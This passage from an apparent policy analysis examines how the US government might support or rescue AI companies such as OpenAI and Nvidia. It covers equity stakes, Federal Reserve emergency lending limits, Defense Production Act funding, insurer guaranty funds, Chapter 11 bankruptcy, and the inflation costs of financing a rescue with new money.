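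That calculation leaves out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, which would reduce the gap to $210 billion. But it also assumes that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on those commitments, leaving nothing for its other costs. OpenAI's revenue has since exceeded the $30 billion it projected for 2026, but had stopped growing by November. To close the gap, OpenAI needs investors or smaller commitments. The gap becomes a public problem only if neither is available and the government chooses to step in.

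Warren objects to arrangements in which taxpayers bear the risk while executives and shareholders keep the gains, but she does not oppose all support. Both letters describe tax credits and loan guarantees as important tools for critical industries.

### From guarantees to public ownership

Public ownership would address that objection at least in part. On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The idea came partly from the industry. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites reporting that Altman first pitched it to Trump in early 2025. Companies would hand over shares voluntarily, and the government would use the returns for public purposes, such as dividends for every household.

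By July, Altman was reportedly proposing that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In June, Anthropic was staying out of the plan (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so its directors would now have to justify such a gift to many more outside investors.

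Trump has said that public stakes in AI companies would make Americans rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The sums are smaller than that suggests. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, or about $150 per US resident. If the company paid out 2% of its value each year, each resident would receive $3 a year. A company still losing money would probably pay nothing, so the fund holding the stake would have to sell shares to give households any cash.

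Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50%. In the same example, that stake would be worth about $1,500 per resident. His bill would also let the government block company decisions that could harm Americans, which a 5% holder normally can't do. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, opposed the bill and warned against fusing companies with government in any way. He feared that officials who controlled AI could use it for surveillance and censorship.

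*Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that by December, senior White House officials thought a government stake in the chip maker Nvidia deserved serious attention. A donated stake costs the Treasury nothing and gives the company no cash, because the existing shareholders pay by owning a smaller part of the company. If the government buys newly issued shares instead, public money goes into the company and can keep a weak company in business.

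### What the Intel stake gave the public

The government's purchase of Intel shares in August 2025 falls between a gift and a rescue. The government paid $20.47 each for 433.3 million new shares, about 17% below the market price. The $8.9 billion came from $5.7 billion in unpaid grants for chip factories and $3.2 billion for a military chip programme. Intel had expected to receive this money without giving up any shares, so taxpayers got a better deal than under the original grants.

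But the government gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in profits from them. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if the company gives up majority control of its factories. The public will therefore share in any recovery but has little say in how Intel achieves it.

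### Would a shareholder government be more likely to rescue?

A government that owns shares in a company has a financial reason to save it, but with a small stake that reason is weak. Suppose a rescue would cost $10 billion. If the company's shares would be worth more than that afterwards, private investors should be willing to fund the rescue, unless markets have frozen. If the shares would be worth only $6 billion, private investors would refuse. A government with a 5% stake would then be spending $10 billion to save $300 million of its own wealth. With a 50% stake it would save $3 billion, which could change a close decision. The French state owned more than half of France Télécom when it rescued the company.

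The political reason may be stronger, even if the stake is small. If millions of households received dividends from AI companies, they would have a reason to oppose policies that reduced those companies' profits. Officials who had promoted the investment would also not want to explain its failure.

A share of revenue can have a similar effect without ownership. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to export the chips, according to Axios' *Trump's drag on corporate America* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described China as a $50 billion opportunity. At 15%, sales of that size would bring the government $7.5 billion, which it would lose if it later banned the exports for security reasons.

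A government stake in an AI company is more likely to benefit the public if the government receives it in exchange for support, can sell it, and leaves regulation to officials who are not responsible for its value. The stake is more likely to protect the company if the government needs the share price to rise or has promised households an income from the stake.

### The arguments over public support

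OpenAI bases its case for support on rivalry with China. Lehane warned in March that without quick action, investors' money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. In October he wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States.

This is a better argument for transformers and power lines than for guarantees on AI debt. Factories and homes can still use a stronger grid if AI disappoints, but repaying lenders who financed an empty data centre would add no electricity or computing power.

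Government purchases of computing are easier to defend, because the public gets something it can use, but they can still include a hidden subsidy. If the government agreed to pay $1 billion a year for ten years and a glut then cut the market price of the same computing to $600 million a year, it would overpay by $400 million a year. That extra money would make the developer's lenders more likely to be repaid.

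Brookings accepts that public support may be justified but wants conditions attached from the start. In 1862, Congress gave railway companies land and 30-year loans to build a line across the continent. The companies then borrowed privately against the same assets and charged high rates in towns that had no other railway. Congress did not create a regulator until 1887. Brookings argues that publicly financed computing should be open to all customers on fair terms, so that the government does not pay to create another monopoly.

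Opponents of any rescue include free-market conservatives, the Open Markets Institute, and the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence in Washington. Anti-monopoly campaigners worry that a rescue would preserve the power of the largest technology companies, while free-market writers object to the state choosing which companies succeed. Both groups can cite Sacks's argument that a competitor would replace a failed company.

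That argument works well for one failed developer but has little bearing on several failing at once, or on a life insurer that has lent to all of them. Opponents of bailouts have their strongest case against protecting shareholders, who chose the risk and would have kept the profits. It would be much harder to refuse to protect retirees whose annuities depend on the insurer.

### Are tax breaks already a bailout?

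In November 2025, Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argued in the Wall Street Journal that the public may already be bailing out AI. They pointed to public funds and regulatory changes that would protect companies if private investors pulled back. Warren cites the article in both letters.

One of the largest existing benefits is a tax rule that Congress restored in 2025. It lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including chips, in the year they start using it. Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips and pays tax at 21%:

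1. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $420 million in tax each year.
2. If it can deduct everything at once, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year.
3. The total is the same, but at an interest rate of 6% the five smaller savings are worth only about $1.9 billion today, so the faster deduction is worth about $225 million, or roughly 2% of the price.

Through the deduction, the Treasury also shares the company's losses. If the chips turn out to be worthless, the company loses $7.9 billion after tax and the Treasury loses $2.1 billion. This loss-sharing is the best argument for calling the deduction a bailout. But the Treasury also takes 21% of the profit if the chips succeed, and a bakery that buys ovens gets the same deduction. A company with no profits gets no immediate benefit.

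The tax rule is a subsidy for investment, and it probably makes the build-out larger. Unlike a bailout, it costs the government money even if no company fails, and it doesn't commit the government to repay anyone's lenders. Someone could therefore support the deduction but oppose a rescue, or dislike the deduction but accept a rescue in a panic.

### Huang's return to Nvidia

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct raised national-security questions. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. The board reinstated him six days later, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

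Trump had repeatedly called for Huang's return. He told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and convinced them, and that convincing them had become easier once the shares were "dropping forty, fifty percent". The board confirmed that it had received input from senior levels of government, and said this input had satisfied it that Huang's return posed no national-security risk.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Nvidia should choose an outsider. He then joked that Huang was "on the outside now" (Pringle, 2026, *Scott Bessent has changed his tune on Nvidia leadership*).

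Casiano and Sorace (2026) report in *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* that by 1 December Trump was saying he had prevented a market collapse. Nobody can test what would have happened without him. By his own figures, shareholders had not recovered all their losses, because a $100 share that falls 40% to $60 and then rises 30% is worth only $78.

Several commentators called the episode a bailout. *The NVIDIA Bailout* (Siegler, 2026) compares it with the emergency fixes of the financial crisis and suggests that a continued fall in Nvidia's shares could have been dangerous even if the company never failed. *Trump’s push to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Reklaitis, 2026) also draws parallels with 2008. In an article on the episode, David Dayen argues that the stock market rules Washington, according to RealClearPolitics' summary, *The Jensen Huang Bailout*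 (2026).

It was not a bailout in the usual sense, because no public money or guarantee is known to have gone to Nvidia or its investors. Nvidia was also very profitable and in no danger of missing a payment, whereas the firms the government rescued in 2008 were unable, or nearly unable, to pay what they owed.

The public could still be harmed if officials became reluctant to enforce export controls because a case might hurt Nvidia's share price. That would weaken security, and the harm would not appear in any budget. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, had smuggled them. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, publicly questioned the basis for the assurance that Huang's return posed no risk.

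Trump cited the share price, but he also said he feared that China would recruit Huang to run Huawei or another company. Trump and Huang are also close allies. The episode is therefore good evidence that this White House will intervene to help an AI company it considers important, but weaker evidence that it would spend tens of billions of dollars on one, since a phone call costs nothing and needs no vote in Congress.

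### What a denial is worth

Officials have good reason to deny planning a rescue, whatever they would do in a crisis, because admitting it would encourage lenders to take more risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government would rescue AI lenders, and that officials always deny planning a rescue if they would refuse one and deny it 90% of the time if they would agree to one. After a denial, the estimated chance of a rescue should fall only to about 47%.

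When officials have ruled out bailouts in the past, they have often kept their word about the companies or investors they named but helped others. On 15 September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said he had never considered it appropriate to risk taxpayers' money on Lehman Brothers, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue AIG. On 12 March 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen ruled out a bailout for the owners of Silicon Valley Bank, and that evening the government protected all the bank's depositors.

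The AI statements are narrow too. Altman spoke about guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, not about its suppliers, its landlords or their lenders. Sacks gave a reason for letting one developer fail. Less than three weeks later, he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, which is the kind of argument officials use to justify a rescue. He has since left the government, and his successors are free to disagree with him.

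Altman's statement is also a poor guide to what OpenAI would do if it ran out of money. It is easy for a company to reject government help while private investors are still willing to fund it. When a company is close to bankruptcy, its employees and creditors want it to accept any offer, and its directors may have a duty to consider one.

Officials' actions so far are more informative than their statements. They took shares in Intel using money already set aside for the company, claimed part of Nvidia's Chinese revenue and pressed Nvidia's board to rehire Huang, all without a new appropriation from Congress. In a crisis, the same officials would probably start with whatever they could do quickly under existing powers, and the limits of those powers would matter more than what they had said beforehand.

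## Law: what could be done without Congress, and what could not

Since 2010, US law has barred the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing company, so the Fed could not rescue an AI developer the way it rescued AIG. It could still support the whole corporate bond market, including AI borrowers. The Treasury and other departments have powers that could reach AI companies or their suppliers, but most of these have too little funding for a large rescue.

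### What the Federal Reserve may buy

In ordinary times the Federal Reserve may buy US government bonds, debt that federal agencies have issued or fully guaranteed, some short-term debt of states and cities, foreign government debt, gold and certain short-term trade bills. The Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations* doesn't list corporate bonds or shares. The Fed must also buy Treasury bonds in the open market, after investors have bought them, so it can't finance a bailout by giving new money directly to the Treasury.

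The list leaves one opening, because the Federal Reserve could in principle buy a data-centre bond without declaring an emergency if Congress authorised a full federal guarantee of it. The guarantee would be the bailout, and the Federal Reserve would pay for the bond with newly created money.

### The five tests for emergency lending

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act once let the Federal Reserve lend to any person or company in an emergency. After the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ended lending "for the purpose of aiding a failing firm", as the Federal Reserve (2015) put it in a letter. Emergency loans must now go through a programme that passes five tests, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Availability and terms of credit* (2022):

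1. Circumstances must be "unusual and exigent". No figure defines this, but at least five members of the seven-member board must normally vote for the programme.
2. Eligibility must be broad. The programme has to supply cash to an identifiable market or part of the financial system, and at least five borrowers must qualify. Its purpose can't be to keep specific companies out of bankruptcy.
3. Borrowers must be solvent. A company fails if it is in bankruptcy, has generally not paid its undisputed debts for 90 days, or looks insolvent to the Federal Reserve on other evidence.
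4. The loan must have adequate security. The Federal Reserve decides how much it will lend against each kind of collateral, with the aim of protecting taxpayers.
5. The Treasury Secretary must approve the programme in advance.

Borrowers also pay more than the normal market interest rate, and new lending stops after a year unless the board and the Treasury Secretary renew the programme.

The solvency test is loose because the Federal Reserve may rely on a chief executive's written statement that the company is not in bankruptcy and has been paying its debts. A company that owes $10 billion and has contracts worth $6 billion could truthfully sign that statement as long as it had the cash to keep paying. The Federal Reserve could still reject the company after reading its accounts.

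### Three requests to the Federal Reserve

A loan to a failing AI company would not pass the second test, however good the collateral. Lending to four other troubled companies as well would not help, because the Federal Reserve (2015) ruled out programmes designed to save any number of specific firms. Rivalry with China would make no difference, because strategic importance is not one of the tests. A separate power allows emergency loans of up to 90 days against US government debt, but a company about to fail is unlikely to have much of that debt left.

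A programme open to all investment-grade bonds could be legal under section 13(3). That section gives the Federal Reserve a power to lend, so in 2020 it lent to a special purpose entity, which bought the bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's *Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility*, the programme also accepted some companies that had lost their investment-grade rating after 22 March 2020. A similar rule could cover an AI company downgraded during a crash.

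Such a programme would now help AI borrowers a great deal. If it bought new bonds in the proportions that non-financial companies issued them in 2026, about $31 billion of every $100 billion would go to advanced computing. But specialist cloud companies with lower credit ratings would get nothing directly.

Finding someone to take the first losses would be harder. In 2020 the Treasury took that role in the Federal Reserve's bond-buying programme, using money from Congress. A December 2020 law, which White & Case's *Unlucky* traces to Senator Patrick Toomey, closed that programme and barred the Treasury from using its own emergency fund to back the same one again. The Federal Reserve could still start a new programme without Congress, but it would have to buy safer bonds, take more of the risk itself or persuade lawyers that the new design was different enough from the old one.

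The Federal Reserve could also try something closer to an AI programme. When it adopted its current rule, it cited its crisis-era support for securities backed by student and car loans as an example of what remained legal. Securities backed by data-centre loans might qualify if many issuers could take part, but officials would have to show that they were reviving a market and not saving a few known companies.

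The Federal Reserve can lend most easily to banks with AI losses, because those loans don't require section 13(3). A sound bank can borrow against collateral overnight or for a few weeks. A weaker bank pays a higher rate. If a bank has too little capital, the Federal Reserve generally limits its loans to 60 days in any 120, unless a regulator certifies that the bank is viable. These loans replace cash depositors withdraw, but not capital the bank has lost on data centres. Private credit funds and life insurers are not banks, so they would need a broad emergency programme.

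### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president lend to companies, guarantee private loans and buy goods to expand industries essential to national defence. The president or a department must first formally find that the support is needed. A finding that covered AI computing would require a broad reading of the Act, but its section on loan guarantees already includes providers of critical infrastructure.

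According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), loans or guarantees that total more than $50 million require notice to Congress, and purchases or subsidies above that amount require an act of Congress. The president can waive these rules in a declared national emergency.

Money is the tighter limit. Congress set aside $1 billion in July 2025, and by late October 2026 the Energy Department had announced plans to spend up to about $590 million of it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The remaining $400 million or so would pay for about 4% of a $10 billion data centre.

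Guarantees would let a department support more loans with the same money, because it needs to set aside only their expected cost. In the opening example, a $10 billion guarantee had an expected cost of $1.2 billion. At that rate, $400 million could support about $3.3 billion of loans.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted an extension as part of a stopgap law that the president signed in early September. Nearby extensions in the draft run only to 11 December, so these powers may need renewing within days. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend them for five years and limit how the government uses the Act to buy shares. Only Congress can grant the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department has requested for the Act in the 2027 budget, mainly for minerals, chemicals and weapons.

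### Tax credits, energy loans and government contracts

A company with no profits can take the chip-factory tax credit, formally the advanced manufacturing investment credit, as cash. Congress created it to bring chip production back to the United States, as the Senate Banking Committee letter notes. Data centres don't make chips, so extending the credit to them, as OpenAI wanted, would need a new law. Under the 2022 law, the credit covers only projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

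The Energy Department can lend to power plants and grid projects if it sees a reasonable prospect of repayment. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. If a technology company stopped buying power from a plant like this, the owner could sell it to others. Taxpayers' risk is therefore smaller than on a loan for the data centre itself, which the department's loan programmes don't cover.

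Departments can also buy computing, but only with money Congress has provided. The current stopgap law bars the Defense Department from using its funds to start new production, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The government can usually cancel its contracts for its own convenience, so a lender can't rely on them as it would on a 15-year lease signed by Microsoft.

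### The Treasury's emergency fund

The Exchange Stabilization Fund is the most flexible source of money available without Congress. It was created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar, and it lets the Treasury Secretary deal in currencies, credit and securities with the president's approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026) put its liquid assets at $27.8 billion in February. That is about a quarter of the $105 billion Nvidia has guaranteed in Ohio, and less than the $49.5 billion the Treasury spent on General Motors.

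The fund also holds $176 billion of special drawing rights, a reserve asset issued by the International Monetary Fund. The Treasury could temporarily sell these to the Federal Reserve for dollars. If it then used the dollars to buy AI companies' debt, the government would be rescuing the industry with newly created money, much as Hayes predicts.

The legal basis would be weak, because the fund's use must be consistent with US obligations on orderly exchange rates, and a failed data centre has little to do with those. But the Treasury has stretched the law before. In 2008 it used the fund to guarantee money-market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, and argued that this protected the dollar. The guarantee earned $1.2 billion in fees and cost nothing, but Congress prohibited the Treasury from doing so again. In 2025 the Treasury used the fund to offer $20 billion to Argentina,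 which drew and repaid $2.5 billion.

### What a new act of Congress could do

Congress could remove any of these limits. In March 2020 it gave the Treasury $500 billion to support Federal Reserve programmes and to lend to airlines and businesses critical to national security, according to Labonte and Tang's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV*. Lawmakers could easily define a similar category that includes AI companies.

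The direct loans from 2020 suggest that lending in that category is risky. The Treasury made 35 of them, and 12 of the borrowers had defaulted by February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### When a bank or life insurer fails

Deposit insurance would protect some victims of an AI crash without any decision about AI. If data-centre loans ruined a bank, the FDIC would cover deposits up to the insured limit, using a fund that banks pay into in advance. AI companies would still owe the loans, which the FDIC would collect or sell. Protecting deposits above that limit, as in 2023, would require a new decision by the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary.

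State guaranty funds protect customers of life insurers, but they generally raise the money only after an insurer fails. The insurer in the earlier example has $100 billion of assets and owes policyholders $92 billion. Suppose this time that it has put $30 billion, an extreme share, into data-centre debt, which then loses 40% of its value.

1. The loss is $12 billion. It wipes out the owners' $8 billion cushion and leaves the insurer $4 billion short.
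2. A state regulator takes over. The remaining $88 billion covers about 96 cents of each dollar owed to policyholders.
3. Guaranty funds make up the difference, but only up to a cap, often about $300,000 per person. If $82 billion of the promises fall under the cap, the funds need about $3.6 billion. Policyholders with larger claims lose the other $0.4 billion.
4. Each state's fund bills the surviving life insurers in proportion to their premiums there.
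5. In most states, those insurers subtract the bill from their state taxes over five to ten years. If these states account for 80% of the total, they give up about $2.9 billion in revenue, and insurers elsewhere bear about $0.7 billion.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), the host says 40 states have such tax credits, while Dayen says 44. Even in those states, insurers bear part of the cost because they have to wait for the credits. At 6% interest, $100 returned in ten yearly instalments is worth about $74 today.

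In the example, someone with a $1 million policy and a $300,000 cap would lose about $30,000, because the insurer's remaining assets would still pay 96% of the $700,000 above the cap. The host also says this person would lose the full $700,000, which would be true only if the insurer had nothing left.

### Is this a hidden AI bailout?

Dayen took the claim from *Private Credit's State Backstop*, a 2026 paper by Andrew Granato and Pranjal Drall. They argue that a private equity firm can also collect fees for managing the money of an insurer it owns, and that it doesn't share the cost if the insurer fails. In 2024, privately placed debt and similar assets made up 49.5% of new investment by insurers owned by private equity, compared with about 14% at unaffiliated insurers.

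Drall's example is Blue Owl, an investment firm that wanted to pay departing investors in one of its private funds. Shares in a publicly traded Blue Owl fund with nearly the same loans were selling at 80 cents on the dollar. According to Drall, an affiliated insurer agreed to buy loans from the private fund at 99 cents. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove the insurer overpaid, because shares in a fund can trade below the value of its loans for other reasons, such as high fees.

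KBRA, an agency that rates private debt, answers that guaranty funds are a last resort for policyholders, not a standing guarantee of private credit. A white paper from ICLE, a free-market research centre, finds that private credit does not raise life insurers' risk of insolvency. Granato and Drall estimate that insolvencies could follow if more than 15% of private credit loans defaulted. The disagreement is largely about defaults on a scale that nobody has seen since private equity moved into life insurance.

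After a failure, the data-centre company still owes its debts and the insurer's owners lose their stake, so "hidden AI bailout" is the wrong name for what the funds do. The $2.9 billion in the example comes to less than $10 per US resident. Granato and Drall are more convincing about what happens before a failure, because policyholders who expect protection have little reason to check where their money goes.

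The system might also fail under a large loss. Granato points out that no major insurer has gone through it, and doubts that dozens of states could simultaneously handle a failure the size of AIG's. State laws commonly cap a fund's annual collections at about 2% of premiums. If retirees faced years of frozen savings, Congress would come under heavy pressure to step in, which would require a new decision.

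### Bankruptcy with the machines still running

An AI company that can't pay its debts would normally file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The filing stops lenders from seizing its property, so the company can keep serving customers while a court oversees a sale or a new agreement with creditors.

Suppose the company owes $8 billion to lenders who hold its campus as collateral and $2 billion to suppliers and bondholders who have none. It borrows another $300 million to keep operating, and the case costs $100 million. The campus sells for $5 billion and everything else for $500 million.

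The new lenders and the lawyers get their $400 million first. The campus lenders get $5 billion, and the $3 billion they are still owed is added to the suppliers' and bondholders' claims. These claims total $5 billion and $100 million is left, so these creditors get 2 cents for each dollar they are owed. Shareholders get nothing. The buyer takes the campus without the old debts. If the highest bidder is foreign, the government can block the sale on national-security grounds without spending anything.

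A bankrupt tenant can give up its lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. On a new 20-year lease at $1 billion a year, the landlord can claim $3 billion instead of $20 billion, and may collect only a few cents on the dollar. To be repaid, the landlord's lenders then depend on a new tenant or on a guarantor such as Nvidia, whose promise survives the tenant's bankruptcy.

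### Who decides, who is protected and who bears the loss

| Route | Who decides | Who is protected | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loan to one failing AI company | Nobody; the law forbids it | Nobody | The company's owners and creditors |
| Federal Reserve programme for investment-grade bonds | Federal Reserve board and Treasury Secretary | Companies that issue the bonds and investors who hold them | The Treasury first, if it contributes; then the Federal Reserve |
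| Ordinary Federal Reserve loans to banks | Regional Federal Reserve banks | Banks and their depositors | The bank's owners; the Federal Reserve if collateral falls short |
| Defense Production Act | The president or a department; Congress for more money | Suppliers, energy companies and their lenders | Federal taxpayers |
| Chip-factory tax credit | Congress | Owners of chip factories | Federal taxpayers |
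| Energy Department loans | Energy Department | Power and grid companies | Their owners first, then federal taxpayers |
| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury Secretary, with the president's approval | Whoever the Treasury supports, if the use is legal | Federal taxpayers |
| Government computing contracts | Departments, with money from Congress | Companies that sell computing, and their lenders | Federal taxpayers, if the price is too high |
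| New act of Congress | Congress and the president | Whoever the act covers | Usually federal taxpayers |
| Deposit insurance | Automatic up to $250,000 | Bank depositors | The failed bank's owners and creditors, then other banks |
| State guaranty funds | Automatic up to state caps, once a court declares the insurer insolvent | Policyholders | The insurer's owners, policyholders above the cap, other insurers and state taxpayers |
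| Chapter 11 | A bankruptcy court and the creditors | Customers and the working business | Shareholders first, then unsecured creditors, then secured lenders |

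## Household data: who pays when money loses value

The federal government's loss on a rescue can fall on people who pay income tax this year, on people who will pay it in twenty years, or on anyone who holds dollars while prices rise. Household surveys show that unexpected inflation costs older people with deposits and bonds the most, and that many younger people with mortgages gain from it.

### Three ways to pay $500 billion

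A loss of $500 billion comes to about $1,500 per US resident, but hardly anyone would pay exactly that.

Congress could raise everyone's federal income tax by the same percentage. To collect an extra $500 billion in one year, it would have to add nearly a fifth to each bill. The highest-earning tenth of taxpayers pay about 70% of this tax, so they would pay about $350 billion of the increase. A single worker who earns $50,000 would pay about $700 more.

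If the Treasury borrowed the $500 billion at 5% instead, the interest would cost $25 billion a year, or about $75 per resident, for as long as the debt lasted. Later taxpayers would pay for the rescue, rather than the bondholders, who would earn the interest. Borrowing wouldn't make the rescue cheaper, because $25 billion a year forever is worth $500 billion today at that interest rate.

The Federal Reserve could also create the money and leave it in circulation permanently. The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* put M2, which covers cash, most bank deposits and retail money-market funds, at $23.5 trillion in October 2026. Adding $500 billion would increase M2 by 2.1%. If people kept spending money at the same pace and the economy produced no more than before, prices would end up 2.1% higher. This one-time increase would roughly equal an extra year of inflation at the Federal Reserve's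 target.

M2 had grown by $1.3 trillion, or 5.9%, over the previous twelve months. The rescue money would equal less than five months of that growth.

### Why prices might not rise by 2.1%

The simple calculation comes from an identity that Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, uses to explain inflation risk:

M × V = P × Q

M is the money stock, V is the number of times a year that people spend the average dollar, P is the price level and Q is output. Prices rise by 2.1% only if V and Q stay the same, but both could change in a crash. Frightened households and companies hold on to money, so V falls. A drop of about 2% in V would cancel the price rise. If factories and workers are idle, some of the extra spending raises Q instead of P.

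Prices could rise much more. The Federal Reserve directly controls only the monetary base, which is cash and bank reserves. In October the base was $5.5 trillion, and M2 was 4.3 times as large. If banks used their new reserves to lend until that ratio was restored, M2 would grow by about $2.1 trillion, and the same calculation would give a price rise of about 9%.

Banks have had much less reason to do this since 2008, when the Federal Reserve began paying interest on reserves. A bank that can earn 4% on reserves without risk has no need to make a doubtful loan at 5%. The economist Scott Sumner argues in Econlib (2015) that interest makes new reserves "much like government debt", so quantitative easing mostly swaps one kind of public debt for another.

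On this view, money creation costs taxpayers almost as much as borrowing. At an interest rate of 4%, the Federal Reserve would pay banks $20 billion a year on $500 billion of reserves and have that much less to send to the Treasury. The rate can also change overnight. *The hidden costs of modern monetary policy* gives the example of a central bank that buys €100 billion of ten-year bonds paying 1%. If its policy rate then rises from 1% to 3%, the public sector's yearly interest bill rises from €1 billion to €3 billion. If private investors had kept the bonds, the bill would have stayed at €1 billion. For a $500 billion rescue, each extra percentage point would cost $5 billion a year, and the increase would come while the central bank was fighting inflation.

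The Federal Reserve can also withdraw the money it created. If its loans to AI companies went bad, it couldn't sell them for what it had paid, but it could sell some of its Treasury bonds and cancel the dollars it received. Prices would then be unlikely to stay higher. The Federal Reserve would lose the interest on those bonds, and taxpayers would bear the cost after all. Sumner thinks only permanent increases in the monetary base have large effects on spending, and that years of money creation had a weak effect in Japan because people believed the increases were temporary.

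A lasting 2.1% price rise would therefore happen only if the Federal Reserve allowed it. The Fed targets 2% inflation and would normally raise interest rates to prevent such a rise.

### The inflation tax

If prices do rise, people who hold money lose purchasing power. With π as the rise in prices, the loss is

M × π / (1 + π)

If prices rise 2.1%, the holders of the existing $23.5 trillion of M2 lose about $490 billion of purchasing power. The spender of the new $500 billion gains the same amount, since at the higher prices that money buys only what $490 billion would have bought before. Economists call this a tax because it transfers purchasing power from the holders of existing money to the spender of the new money.

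But most M2 is money that banks owe their customers. When deposits lose value, much of what depositors lose goes to people who have borrowed from banks, including homeowners. Only about $52 billion of the $490 billion is a loss on cash, which the central bank issues.

The government gains far more on its own debt. Investors and the Federal Reserve hold more than $30 trillion of it, mostly with payments fixed in dollars. An unexpected 2.1% rise in prices would cut the debt's real value by about $600 billion, or somewhat less because some bonds rise with inflation. Bondholders could lose more than all cash holders combined, although the formula for money doesn't include them.

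Savers can avoid much of the inflation tax if they expect it. Someone who expects inflation to be 2 percentage points higher will demand about 2 points more interest on a new bond. Cash pays no interest, so its holders can't do this. In *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth*, Doepke and Schneider (2006) note that research on expected inflation concentrates on cash, which makes up a larger share of poor households' savings than of richer households'. They study surprise inflation, which also reduces the real value of bonds, deposits and loans and therefore redistributes far more wealth.

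### Does it matter who gets the new money first?

Richard Cantillon, an eighteenth-century banker, described what happens when a country discovers gold or silver:

1. The mine owners and their workers become richer and buy more meat, wine and wool.
2. Prices of those goods rise first. The farmers who sell them earn more and spend more themselves.
3. Landowners who have let their land on long leases, and workers on fixed wages, pay the higher prices before their own incomes have changed.
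4. Leases expire, wages rise and the higher prices spread, but those who received the money late have already lost.

Critics of bailouts often apply this argument to central banks, with Wall Street in place of the mine owners. The Daily Economy's *The Mythology of Cantillon Effects* accepts that early recipients of new money gain in Cantillon's example but objects to its use against modern central banks. An investor who sells the Federal Reserve a $1 million bond has only exchanged one asset for another, whereas a mine owner who digs up $1 million of gold is $1 million richer.

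Sumner adds that the bond dealers earn only tiny commissions on such trades. In *It really, really, really doesn’t matter who gets the money first*, he makes an exception for purchases of assets other than Treasury bonds, because these combine monetary policy with fiscal policy and can benefit the assets' owners.

An AI bailout could easily fall under that exception. A fund might hold $10 billion of data-centre loans that would sell for $6 billion. If the Federal Reserve pays $6 billion, the fund only swaps its loans for cash of equal value. If the Fed pays the full $10 billion, the fund immediately gains $4 billion. Spending that $4 billion before prices rose by 2.1%, rather than afterwards, would save the fund only about $80 million. The overpayment is worth almost 50 times as much, and the fund would gain the same amount if the Treasury overpaid with tax money instead.

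A better modern version of Cantillon's argument is that large central bank purchases raise the prices of bonds, and often of shares and houses, so people who already own these assets can gain whether or not they sell to the central bank. The losers in Cantillon's account also have close equivalents today. A bondholder with ten years of fixed interest is in much the same position as a landowner with a long lease, and many workers still wait a year for a pay rise.

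### A 5% price rise in three households

If prices unexpectedly jump by 5% and then stop rising, a sum fixed in dollars buys about 4.8% less than before, because 1/1.05 is about 0.952.

| Household | Change in purchasing power | When it is felt |
|---|---|---|
| Saver with $200,000 in deposits and bonds | Loses $9,500 | When the saver spends the money |
| Homeowner who owes $300,000 at a fixed rate | Gains $14,300 | Over the life of the mortgage |
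| Renter who earns $50,000 | Loses $2,400 a year | Until wages catch up |

The saver's loss is permanent unless later interest makes up for it. Bonds can do worse than deposits because a bank may soon raise its deposit rate, while a ten-year bond keeps paying its original rate.

The homeowner gains only once their income rises. On a 30-year mortgage at 6%, the payment stays at about $1,800 a month. After the homeowner's income has risen by 5%, that payment takes about $86 less of the old purchasing power each month. A homeowner whose pay never rises gains nothing, because the payment takes the same share of their income. The gain would also be smaller on a floating-rate mortgage if the central bank raised interest rates in response to inflation.

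The renter loses $2,400 if wages take a year to catch up with prices, and twice that if they take two. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, points out that when income rises as fast as prices, a household can buy as much as before. The renter's lease may reduce the loss in the meantime. If $15,000 of yearly spending is rent that can't change until next year, only the other $35,000 of purchases get more expensive, by $1,750 in total.

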